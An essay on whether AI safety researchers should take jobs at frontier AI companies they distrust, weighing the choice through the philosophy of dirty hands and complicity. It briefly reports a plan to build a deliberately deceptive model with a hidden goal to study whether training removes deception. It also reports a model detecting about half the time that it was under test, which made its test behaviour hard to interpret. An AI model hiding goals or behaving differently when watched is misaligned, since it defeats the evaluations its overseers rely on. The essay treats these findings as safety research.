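# Should AI Safety Researchers Join Organisations They Distrust? The Dirty-Hands Problem

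## The choice facing a researcher who fears the project

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the technical work happens inside a few companies that also build the most powerful AI systems. Many people in the field think these companies may cause a catastrophe, and they disagree about whether someone with that fear should work there. Philosophers call the moral worry behind this disagreement the problem of dirty hands, in which a person does what is right on balance but still commits a real wrong by doing it.

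Suppose a researcher puts the chance of advanced AI ending in catastrophe at one in ten or more. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a similar figure for the next decade, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). OpenAI offers this researcher a safety post, perhaps the one it advertised in May 2026 on its Preparedness team, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, she would defend models against data poisoning (corrupted material slipped into their training data), build tools to interpret how AI systems reason, and track how far those systems have automated OpenAI's own engineering and research. The worry behind the post is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps create a more capable version of itself, which then does the same, with less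 and less human supervision.

OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced a target of March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher". A researcher who fears the project can therefore believe both that somebody good should fill the post and that the project that makes the post necessary should not be going ahead.

### What the company does, and what she would do there

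Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and which companies qualify changes over time. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, listed the leaders as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic in the 2024 revision of its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as examples.

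Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Much of the progress has come from using larger models, more computing power and more data, though better algorithms and model designs also contribute. Safety research aims to keep these systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what people want), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and testing for dangerous abilities. People in related jobs write the company's rules for releasing models or protect the trained models from theft.

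Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* includes an eyewitness account of Hubinger presenting a 2023 plan to build a deliberately deceptive variant of Claude, Anthropic's model. The variant would have a public goal that the user knew about and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger's team wanted to see whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, would remove the deception. If it did, the result would be only partly reassuring because, as Hubinger told colleagues, they might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

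The same training method shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from capabilities research. Most people in the field class it as an alignment technique, yet 80,000 Hours grants that it has arguably sped up AI as a whole, because a model that does what people ask is a better product. Researchers call this capability spillover. Most jobs at a frontier company involve neither kind of research. Marketing, sales, fundraising and personnel staff mainly help the company succeed, which 80,000 Hours also counts as speeding up the technology.

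Why would she distrust such a company? She need not think that its people are liars. Competition is reason enough, since every week of holding back gives rivals a chance to take customers, investors and staff. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, tells how safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was under test, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. (OpenAI had also paused its biggest training run for some weeks to tighten security, at real cost.)

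Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts how, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning very advanced AI. The team reportedly did not get it, several senior members left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers at simultaneous meetings, giving each a different reason. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds the reasons weak. OpenAI later spoke of a larger breach of trust without explaining it, so outsiders cannot fully judge the case, but applicants for safety posts will notice the firings.

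A researcher who fears the project may still want the job. Her work could reduce a particular danger even if the company as a whole is making things worse. For example, better protection against the theft of models is useful whoever owns them. She would also have stronger models, more computing power and more information than she could get outside. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals keep developers going. TheWrap reported that he stays because he hopes safety research will make extinction less likely.

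How much distrust should count against taking the job depends partly on how hard the researcher thinks the technical problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks its current methods can solve the problem, given care and competent management. To someone who thinks the problem goes well beyond those methods, he says, the situation looks grim, both at Anthropic and elsewhere. Two applicants could agree on every fact about the company's conduct and still disagree about whether its methods are enough.

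### More than two options

People often argue about this as though the alternatives were to join or to refuse. A qualified researcher has at least seven.

Safety work inside a company offers the best access to the technology, but it has practical drawbacks as well as moral ones. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that a strict contract may prevent a researcher from taking an important discovery outside the company. Critics also worry about safety-washing, in which a company uses safety staff or safety language to look more careful than it is. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports this charge from campaigners in the field.

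She could instead take a capabilities job at the same company, to learn the trade and gain standing for later. One adviser, whom 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously, defends this choice by comparing its effects on capabilities and safety. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person adds a six-thousandth to the work, while having that person trained and well placed could benefit safety much more. This calculation assumes that all 6,000 contribute equally to dangerous progress, which they surely do not; a hire at one of the leading companies probably contributes much more than the average conference author. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse almost anything, but does not rule it out.

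Governments run institutes that study and test advanced models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes pay less than AI companies but still attract people from them. Jade Leung, for example, once led governance work at OpenAI and became the British institute's chief technology officer. But civil servants give up some freedom of speech. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse spent a year in communications at the British institute, then left so that she could speak without restraint.

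Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, both nonprofits, test models for dangerous abilities without belonging to a company that sells them, but they depend on the companies for access to the most advanced unreleased models. 80,000 Hours points out that evaluators and governments may hesitate to hire someone who has worked for a frontier company, especially if they still own shares in it. A researcher who plans to work at a company for a few years and then become an independent evaluator may find that the company job has made that move harder.

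A university post leaves her freer to choose her subject and to publish, but it suits an established professor best. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* warns young academics that changing subject will probably hurt their prospects, but adds that a tenured scholar's standing can give their writing on AI unusual weight.

Campaigning covers very different jobs. PauseAI organises protests and wants an international treaty to halt frontier development until it is safe. Encode and the Secure AI Project press for strong state laws in the United States, and the Midas Project tells the public what AI companies are doing.

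Finally, she could leave the field and, for example, write software for a hospital. She might do this if she decides that she can't contribute to AI safety from outside a company and isn't willing to work inside one. Leaving is the only option that keeps her out of AI entirely, but it also means doing nothing about a danger she rates at one in ten, which is not true of her other options.

### How the choice arose

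For most of its history, the safety movement played what Transformer calls an "inside game". Its members took jobs at the leading companies, in government and at think tanks, hoping to steer AI development from there. OpenAI was an early test of this approach. Safety-minded researchers held senior positions there, but some concluded that seniority was not enough to steer the company.

In 2021 seven of them left and founded Anthropic, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they did not take safety seriously enough. Some added that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Altman played a part. According to their own account in Vox, the founders wanted a company that put safety first from the start. They also believed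 that nobody could lead on safety through theory alone, and that they would have to build advanced models themselves.

The best-known departure over safety in the AI industry, from OpenAI, produced another frontier AI company, Anthropic. Hardly any individual can do the same, but later researchers who distrusted OpenAI could join people who had distrusted it too. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the safety community. Many of them came through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good.

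By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and shares on the Nasdaq, and part of the AI safety community had turned against it. The day before trading began, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that they accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to get there first. The signatures are a poor measure of opinion among safety researchers, because people who want AI to advance faster also signed. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was showing that careful development could succeed commercially, so that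 AI companies would compete on safety.

The underlying disagreement is about strategy. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter from the same month, describes one camp that wants to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities and another that wants the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. The second camp thinks a good researcher helps by joining Anthropic, while some in the first consider it close to desertion. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining, and told the interviewer Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that nobody serious about safety can work at Anthropic.

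### What 80,000 Hours advises

Many people facing this decision have turned to 80,000 Hours, whose advice has changed. In June 2023, its guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the attractions of a job. In August 2024, after the upheavals at OpenAI, 80,000 Hours rewrote the guide to say that a wish to influence the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" for joining. With light edits, that version was still the organisation's guide in September 2026.

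The guide's verdict is "it's complicated". It favours roles aimed directly at catastrophic risk: safety research, security, the design of release policies, and some governance work. It advises against nearly all other roles unless readers trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them win. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose primary effect is to speed progress towards AI that transforms the world. It advises those who do join to keep friends and savings outside the company and stay ready to quit.

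The tone changed in autumn 2026. On 22 October, 80,000 Hours (2026) urged company staff to ask whether their project was their best chance of delaying recursive self-improvement or keeping it from going wrong, and to move at once if it was not. On 3 November, Wiblin called on employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign and speak out. On 30 November, Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* reported that Claire Zabel, who directs grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks most people should do one of three things: influence AI companies as employees or outside advocates, influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that pays off quickly. For employees already at these companies, how they use their voice might matter more than the rest of their work.

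Influencing the company is thus again a reason to work there, but now through open pressure and within a limited time. Rodriguez thinks a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months. If a young researcher has a year and needs three months to change jobs, she has nine useful months left, and each month of delay uses up about 11% of them. The skills and connections she would gain for later, one of the main attractions in the 2024 guide, then lose most of their value. The advice therefore depends on the forecast, because they regain that value if the forecast is wrong and she has a decade.

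This advice comes from 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses these ties and has recently criticised Anthropic despite them.

### The questions in order

A researcher offered a job at an organisation she distrusts has to ask first whether a justified act can still leave her with something to answer for. If it can't, she can simply compare the likely benefits and harms. If it can, she faces the problem of dirty hands, familiar from Sartre's play of that name, and even the right decision may leave a moral remainder in the form of guilt, a debt or a duty of repair. She then needs to know how complicit she would be, meaning how much responsibility she would bear for wrongs that others carry out with her help. A safety researcher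 may not bear the same responsibility as an engineer who scales up the models.

Next, the researcher has to judge whether the race argument holds for this company. Companies defend themselves with this argument, which is that a careful developer should keep building because less careful rivals will build anyway. Even if it holds, it justifies the company's existence but not yet her presence there. She also has to estimate what she would add, given her replaceability (the degree to which someone else would do the same work if she refused), whether her research would mostly make the product better, and whether executives ever change a decision when employees object.

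If the answers favour joining, she still has to settle her terms while she can bargain. These include her red lines, the conditions under which she will refuse a task or resign. She must also keep her judgement independent among colleagues whose wealth depends on the company. Before signing, she should weigh joining against what she could do from outside, and consider the harm that might follow if she declined and someone less worried took the post. Once inside, she will have to decide, perhaps more than once, whether to leave and whether to do so quietly.

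## Deciding whether joining would be a wrong

Sartre's *Dirty Hands*, the play that gave the problem its name, opened in Paris in April 1948. It is set in Illyria, an invented country in eastern Europe whose Regent has sided with Germany in the Second World War. Hugo, an industrialist's son, has left his family and class for the communist Proletarian Party. He puts out its newspaper but wants more dangerous work. Hoederer, the party's general secretary, wants to share power with the Regent's fascists and a resistance movement of liberals and nationalists after the war. A committee votes four to three to let him open negotiations. The losing faction gets Hugo a job as Hoederer's secretary so that Hugo can kill him.

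Before the killing, the two men argue. Hugo says that the party exists to make its ideas win and that years of trickery and compromise will ruin it. He is most shocked that Hoederer means to lie to his own comrades. Hoederer answers that he didn't invent lying, that it grew out of a society divided into classes, and that only the end of classes will end it. He accuses Hugo of using purity as an excuse for doing nothing. He says his own hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" He warns that if the talks fail, the Regent's troops will fight on and a hundred thousand men or more will die. Hugo replies, with difficulty, that if so, it is so much the worse.

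Hoederer wins this exchange, but Sartre doesn't let it settle the matter. Hugo grows to love Hoederer, can't bring himself to shoot him, and comes back to accept his help. He then finds Hoederer kissing Hugo's wife and fires three times. After two years in prison, Hugo learns that the party has since adopted Hoederer's policy on Moscow's advice. The policy has probably saved a hundred thousand lives, although the Germans invaded at once. The party now honours Hoederer and wants Hugo to forget the killing and take a new name. Hugo refuses, insists that the policy was wrong and that Hoederer died for it, and goes out to face the party's gunmen.

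Right-wing audiences welcomed the play as anti-communist, and communists threatened cinemas that showed the 1951 film. But it is hard to say whether the play favours Hugo or Hoederer. Much of what Hoederer predicted comes true, and the party carries out his policy by lying to its members, as Hugo feared. Siding with Hugo is also difficult because he refuses to lie to his comrades but shoots Hoederer, who is one of them.

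### Walzer's argument

The American political theorist Michael Walzer turned Hoederer's question into a philosophical problem. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) answers that nobody governs innocently, but that someone who governs can still do the right thing. Other philosophers had just been debating whether a person can ever face a choice in which both options are wrong. Thomas Nagel thought so, at least when someone must either break an important principle or allow a disaster. R. B. Brandt thought that a person who reasoned carefully would always find an acceptable option.

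The argument runs roughly as follows. We know that some acts, such as deceit and torture, are bad before we work out their consequences in a particular case. Good people go into politics to achieve something worthwhile. There they compete with people who will lie and cheat, so they sometimes fail unless they do the same. When enough depends on success, they ought to lie and cheat too. But the importance of the goal doesn't change what kind of acts these are, so a person can do what he ought to do and still be guilty of a wrong.

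Walzer tests this on two cases. In one, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss, who controls votes in part of the city. The candidate hates the idea. He may doubt his own motives, or fear that such deals will leave him unable to do what he is running to do. Walzer thinks we hope he will make the deal, and that we want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it. In the other, harsher case, a new leader who took office promising to end a colonial war learns that bombs will go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours and that a captured rebel probably knows where they are. The leader orders the man tortured, though he has always said that torture is wrong without exception.

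This leader thinks he has committed a crime, and Walzer agrees, so sadness alone is not enough. St Augustine's melancholy soldier, by contrast, was sad to kill in a just war but did not think it wrong. The leader's willingness to admit and bear his guilt is also the only evidence he can give the public that he is good enough to hold power, since a politician without morals would pretend that his hands were clean. In *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, Nick and de Wijze (2023) open their survey of the later debate with this passage.

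Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, can resist in several ways. They might say that each decision should rest on its own circumstances, so that someone who calculates honestly can be mistaken but never guilty. Walzer replies that nobody lives like that, because we share rules with other people and have to explain ourselves when we break them. Utilitarians might also say that the rules only summarise what has worked in the past, but people who break them don't talk that way. When Hamlet says that he must be cruel only to be kind, he admits the cruelty while defending it. R. M. Hare had a subtler account, in which guilt is useful because it keeps us from breaking good rules too readily. Walzer answers that people who accepted this explanation would stop feeling guilty, because someone who believes he has done nothing wrong has no reason to feel guilt, however useful it might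 be.

These replies show how people think and talk about broken rules. They don't quite prove that those who break the rules are guilty, and a utilitarian can still say that ordinary moral talk is confused.

Walzer discusses firing squads in which some members get rifles loaded with blanks, so that nobody knows whether he killed the prisoner. He sees no harm in this if the execution is just, since it spares innocent men some pain. But if one of them believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, his belief was never serious. A safety researcher among thousands of employees could take similar comfort, because she will probably never know whether her own work brought a disaster closer. By Walzer's standard, that ignorance should not reassure her if she thinks the project is wrong.

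### What the guilty person owes

If the wrong remains a wrong, the person who did it should presumably do something about it. Walzer looks to Machiavelli, Max Weber and Albert Camus for what that might be, and finds each partly right.

Machiavelli taught that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must learn "how not to be good". He may have to kill his brother, as Romulus did, or lie to the people, as Numa did. If he succeeds, he wins glory and the rest of us forget his crimes. Machiavelli never says what such a man thinks of himself.

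In "Politics as a Vocation" (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted people who do right and leave the results to God with people who hold themselves answerable for the results they can foresee. He thought a politician has to be answerable in this way and, because politics works through violence, puts his soul in danger. Weber's hero knows this and suffers for it. Walzer is suspicious of the suffering, since the hero himself decides how much he suffers and onlookers can't tell conscience from hypocrisy. A chief executive who speaks gravely about the dangers of AI and keeps building it invites the same suspicion.

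In Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian revolutionaries kill and then go willingly to their execution, which they believe atones for the killing. Walzer finds this extreme but likes the principle that a definite crime calls for a definite penalty. He compares it with civil disobedience, where people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. In the fourth century, Basil the Great similarly suggested that soldiers who had killed in war might stay away from communion for three years. But nobody has the authority to impose such penalties on politicians or AI researchers.

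Even without a judge, working out a fitting penance is useful because it requires saying exactly what the crime was. A researcher who feels uneasy about a job but can't say what she would be making up for, or to whom, may not have found a wrong. If she can say, she may also see how to make amends. Robert Nozick suggested that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations. If she helped her employer reassure the public more than the facts justified, for example, she would owe the public a correction.

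The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that when two moral claims conflict and we justifiably override one, it still has force, unlike a belief we find to be false. It leaves a moral remainder, a reason for regret, explanation or amends. In a 1978 essay, he distinguished merely disagreeable acts, such as misleading statements, broken promises and alliances with distasteful people, from morally criminal ones, chiefly acts of violence. He also thought it useful to have politicians who feel this remainder, because people who are reluctant to do such things even when necessary are the most likely to refrain when they don't have to.

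### The contradiction and the ways out of it

Many philosophers think that all this guilt rests on a muddle. C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, points out that Walzer is not saying that the act is good in one respect and bad in another, or that something usually wrong is right this time. The whole act, in its circumstances, is supposed to be both wrong and right. Let A stand for taking the job. Then the trouble comes from four claims:

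1. She ought, all things considered, to do A.
2. A is wrong.
3. If she ought to do A, then A is permissible.
4. If A is wrong, then A is not permissible.

The first and third claims imply that A is permissible, while the second and fourth imply that it is impermissible, so at least one of the four must be false.

Utilitarians reject claim 2. They hold that if taking the job has the best consequences, it is right and the researcher is guilty of nothing. Kai Nielsen, who did not call himself a utilitarian, reached much the same conclusion by arguing that one should always choose the lesser evil. On his view, someone who does so may feel guilty without being guilty.

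Absolutists reject claim 1. For Augustine, Aquinas and Kant, some acts are forbidden whatever the stakes, so no one ever ought to do them. But the usual absolute prohibitions cover acts like intentionally killing or torturing innocent people. A researcher who helps build a machine that might kill people, in the hope of making it safer, breaks no prohibition of that kind, though helping could still be wrong for other reasons.

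On the threshold view, or threshold deontology, which claim is false depends on how much harm the act would prevent. Suppose A breaks a serious moral rule but would prevent an amount of harm h, and the rule stops applying at some high threshold t. If h is below t, A is wrong and she ought not to do it. If h reaches t, she may or even must do it, and it is no longer wrong. Claims 1 and 2 are therefore never true together. But as Coady observes, this also removes the guilt, because someone who weighs the considerations honestly and finds that the threshold has been reached does nothing wrong by breaking the rule.

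Walzer later set a threshold for dirty hands, while trying to keep the idea that the person who acts is still guilty. Coady reports that in Walzer's work from 1977 onwards, dirty hands are permissible only in a "supreme emergency", when the survival of a whole community is in danger. This rule would not allow a politician to give the ward boss contracts. Walzer thinks Britain faced a supreme emergency early in the Second World War, which justified bombing German cities even though deliberately killing civilians remained gravely immoral. He thinks the same bombing was immoral and unjustified later in the war, when defeat no longer threatened.

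A defender of dirty hands can instead reject claim 4. Michael Stocker argues that we often judge an act without telling anyone what to do. If a doctor breaks a promise to her son to treat an emergency, she does what she should, but the boy still has a complaint. Calling the act wrong then means acknowledging his complaint. This makes the idea of dirty hands consistent, but it also makes dirty hands an extreme form of something quite ordinary. That seems to be enough for the researcher. She can ask whether somebody would have a fair complaint against her for taking a job she had good reason to take, even if dirty hands involve no paradox.

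A more drastic route is to say that the "ought" in claim 1 comes from necessity, and that necessity can override morality. Coady accepts that this position is coherent but doubts that it is true. He cites Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in Belsen. A fellow prisoner, a Marxist professor, told her that the need to survive had suspended morality in the camp. She rejected this because it would have meant betraying her principles to save herself.

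### What "necessary" can excuse

People who dirty their hands nearly always say it was necessary, and this is the claim Coady challenges most forcefully. He argues that much of what is called dirty hands isn't immoral in the first place. A prime minister who gives a ministry to a competent coalition partner instead of a better-qualified friend has done something painful but has wronged no one. Much of what troubles people about working at an AI company may be like this. Having colleagues who are growing rich from a dangerous technology can be unpleasant, but it isn't a wrong that one commits.

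A job title also cannot make a wrong acceptable. Some philosophers defend the politician by saying that the office carries special duties that override ordinary ones. Coady replies that a role has moral force only because general morality supports it, and that in emergencies the general duties usually win. He gives the example of a counsellor in Berkeley whose client planned to kill a former girlfriend. The counsellor told the police, who took no further action, and the client killed her. A court held that the counsellor should also have warned the woman or her family, despite the duty of confidentiality. Similarly, a safety researcher who learned of a grave danger could not dismiss it by saying that she had reported it through the proper channel and the rest was up to management.

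Coady's most useful idea here is extrication. A leader who inherits an unjust war may have to go on fighting for a time to end it decently, because pulling out overnight might expose innocent people to slaughter. Coady argues that she can plead necessity only if she is working to change the conditions that make the fighting necessary, for instance by rethinking alliances and removing belligerent officials. The same test applies to anyone who says that the AI race leaves no choice. An insider or company that makes this argument owes some real effort to slow or end the race.

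The way philosophers set up a case can also make a wrong look necessary. Henry Shue, a longtime opponent of torture, once allowed that it might be permissible in extreme circumstances, then decided that stories about ticking bombs belong in "dreamland". Real interrogators don't know that they have the right man, or that he will talk in time. A researcher who imagines that only she could stop a disastrous release may be making up a similar story. Walzer saw this problem. He wrote that politicians commit crimes that they "only think ought to be committed", which is why he wanted the moral penalty to stay high.

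Judged by the size of the threat, AI seems to pass the emergency test more easily than any war. The researcher fears the destruction of humanity, the only imaginable loss that Walzer once ranked above the loss of a community's way of life. But the danger comes partly from the project she would be joining, whereas the British bomber crews had not helped to build the German army. The emergency could justify her in working to restrain the project, but it is much harder to see how it could justify the company in running it, unless the race argument holds.

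### How well the researcher's case fits

Most writers on dirty hands have politicians in mind. Tillyris writes in *Dirty Hands and Suffering* that the problem reveals a rupture between moral and political action. Walzer allows that people can get their hands dirty in private life, but a machine-learning researcher differs in important ways from the politicians he discusses.

Nobody elected the researcher. Walzer's candidate has committed himself to his supporters and owes them a serious attempt to win. The researcher has made no such commitment, and Walzer thinks ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, so the analogy doesn't imply that she has a duty to join. But her lack of a mandate also counts against her if she does join. An election gives a leader at least some authority to take risks on the public's behalf, and the public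 can remove him. No electorate approved the training of frontier models, and voters can't remove the people who decide on it.

The salary matters less than critics suppose. It can't make an otherwise acceptable job wrong, and Walzer's politicians also profit from serving the public. But it does give the researcher a reason to distrust her own reasoning, much as the candidate wonders whether the ward boss's offer tempts him because of the cause or because of his career. She could ask whether she would take the same job for what a government institute pays. The salary also makes it easier to make amends, since she could give some of it away.

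The closest comparison for the researcher is with a soldier. Victor Tadros (2020) defends joining a war that one knows to be unjust in order to make the fighting more restrained. Coady doubts that one volunteer could restrain an army enough to make up for what he would have to do or condone under orders, but is gentler towards a conscript who does what he can to limit the harm. The researcher is more like the volunteer, because she chooses the post freely and has other offers, unlike George, the out-of-work chemist in Williams's example who could take a job in weapons research. But unlike a soldier, she can resign, and most safety work doesn't require her to harm anyone directly. An employee who became alarmed only after years at the company is more like a leader who inherits a war, and might reasonably stay for a time to help put things right.

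It helps her case most that she imposes a risk, while the tortured prisoner suffers for certain. The prisoner also suffers for the benefit of other people. Suppose, for illustration, that capability spillover from her taking the job adds one in a billion to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that her safety work removes three in a billion. Among eight billion people, that is eight expected deaths added and 24 prevented. But she does not sacrifice one group of eight to save another group of 24, because everyone alive has a slightly better chance of surviving than if she had stayed away. It is therefore hard to think of anyone who could complain, as the prisoner can, of being used to save others.

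This is probably the best reason to doubt that a well-judged decision to join leaves any moral remainder, but it has limits. People may resent being put at risk without a say even when their overall risk falls, though their complaint then seems to be mainly against whoever launched the project. Some harms from AI, such as lost jobs, fall on people who may get little of the benefit. The argument also depends on the estimate. If the two figures were reversed, she would have made the world more dangerous, and her good intentions would at most excuse her.

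She can't count on events to settle the question, either. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that a political actor's guilt depends on how things turn out, so he is not guilty if the good result comes. Walzer objects that outcomes have many causes and owe a lot to luck. Whether advanced AI arrives without disaster or causes a catastrophe, the outcome will not by itself show whether she was right to help.

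Finally, other people make the organisation's decisions. Jennifer Rubenstein studied aid agencies that brought food and medicine to refugee camps in the Congo, where armed groups exploited the supplies. The agencies could either abandon people in need or stay and help to prolong the violence. Rubenstein says that such agencies have "spattered hands", because others do the harm and the agencies don't intend it. Coady agrees that these are not cases of dirty hands. A safety researcher whose tests make it easier for a company to release a risky model is in much the same position. Having spattered hands is less serious than having dirty hands, but the researcher still bears some responsibility, and how much depends on one's theory of complicity.

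Cécile Fabre's book on espionage (2022) describes a case that fits model testing well. A country planning an unjust war has no right to spy on its intended victim. But it may have a duty to spy if doing so would reveal that a target is civilian and so keep the country from attacking it. Fabre calls this a second-best justification and thinks that a moral taint remains. By the same reasoning, a company that should not be training a model still ought to test it. The person who runs the tests is then doing necessary work, even though the employer was wrong to create the need for it.

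These differences suggest that joining is often not a case of dirty hands in Walzer's sense, particularly for a researcher who works on security or on tests for dangerous abilities. The clearest cases would arise after she joined and involve her own statements. Suppose the company asks her to sign a safety report that she thinks is too reassuring, and she would lose the chance to stop something worse if she refused. Signing would resemble the bargain with the ward boss, because she would be deceiving identifiable people herself and could say afterwards what she owed them. Whether joining would be a wrong therefore depends largely on how likely the post is to put her in that position.

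### The AI ethicist's version

In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher applied the idea of dirty hands to people who study the ethics of AI. They describe an ethicist who discovers that a technology does harm and must decide whether to work with the large technology companies or avoid them. The dilemma arises when the most effective way to warn people about the technology also strengthens it. Someone who campaigns against social media on social media faces this dilemma, as does a critic of large language models who takes a job at OpenAI.

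They consider the choice under three moral theories. Virtue ethics is concerned with a person's character, and in particular with whether they practise what they preach. An ethicist who doesn't will lose credibility, and with it some power to persuade. The consequentialist case for working inside is that the power is there, but the ethicist may also make the company's products more attractive and lend it respectability, much as in safety-washing. In deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, the test is what would happen if everyone did the same. If every critic allied with the companies, the companies would grow stronger and the problems would remain.

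The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks when applied to safety research. If every researcher who worried about catastrophe refused to work at a frontier company, only people who didn't worry about it would build the models, so refusing is no more attractive than joining as a universal rule. The result of the test also depends on how one describes the choice. A rule such as "join only for work that reduces the danger, and leave if it stops doing so" might well pass.

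Sætra and his co-authors mainly favour outside pressure, though they recommend combining it with work from within. They argue that insiders tend to adopt the company's view of what is possible and spend their time on small technical repairs. They want governments to regulate the companies, with clearer boundaries between those who advise on policy and the businesses it affects. But they acknowledge that an ethicist who stays outside may have no influence or come across as a crank, and that even universities often depend on the industry's money. An insider, they suggest, might take what access the company offers while giving it as little as possible in return.

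Their case is strongest for harms that are already under way and that legislators have time to deal with. It is weaker for someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years, before new laws can take effect, though such a person might also conclude that only governments could stop the race. A whole field can follow their advice to combine work inside and outside the companies, but a researcher with one offer has to choose. For her, the most useful part of their argument may be an exercise they suggest to anyone with ties to the industry, which is to imagine reporting an unwelcome finding to her managers and then to the public, as Timnit Gebru did at Google, and ask whether the company would resist, do nothing or punish her.

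## Measuring one's share in what the organisation does

Thousands of people work at a frontier AI company, and almost any one of them could leave without delaying the next model by much. If that model did serious harm, nearly all of them could truthfully say that the harm would have happened without them. If this were a full excuse, nobody would be responsible except perhaps a few executives. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, avoids this result by holding people responsible for what they take part in. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin look instead at what people contribute to, and think that complicity comes in degrees.

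### Taking part in a joint project

Kutz uses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 as an example. According to the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 1,000 planes carrying 8,000 crewmen started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of civilians and did nothing to bring victory closer. Dividing the deaths equally gives each man three or four. But if one plane had not flown, as many people would have died, so each man could put his share at zero. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) holds every crewman accountable for the firestorm because each intended to play his part in the raid.

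Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), sets out the principle behind this verdict, which is that anyone who intentionally takes part in other people's wrongdoing is accountable for all of it, however little difference their own part made. Most of us assume instead that we are accountable only for harm that we made a difference to or could have controlled.

Kutz explains the idea with a picnic. I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, and neither purchase makes much sense without the picnic we both have in mind. Afterwards each of us can say "we had a picnic", though neither of us produced it alone. Similarly, an employee who works towards a model's launch can say "we launched it", and Kutz thinks she must then accept her part in whatever "we" did.

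Kutz expects people to resist the charge of complicity by describing their jobs narrowly. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. He may dislike the mines, but he keeps working with the company and so remains complicit. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does research in a university laboratory on a technology that the Defense Department is paying for and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project.

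Being accountable in this way doesn't make the Dresden crewmen murderers. What people owe for a collective wrong depends on their position and on who is asking. The blog post suggests that the crewmen owe regret, remembrance, confession and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. A crewman who didn't care what had happened would be morally defective, even if his own bombs had made no difference.

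Kutz's critics think he gives up too much by not requiring that a person's actions contributed to the outcome. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) objects that we hold people to account for an event because their actions help to explain why it happened. Without that link, it is hard to see the point of holding them to account. The objection is strong where somebody contributed nothing. It matters less at an AI company, where the employees' combined work explains why the model exists, even if no single person's work does.

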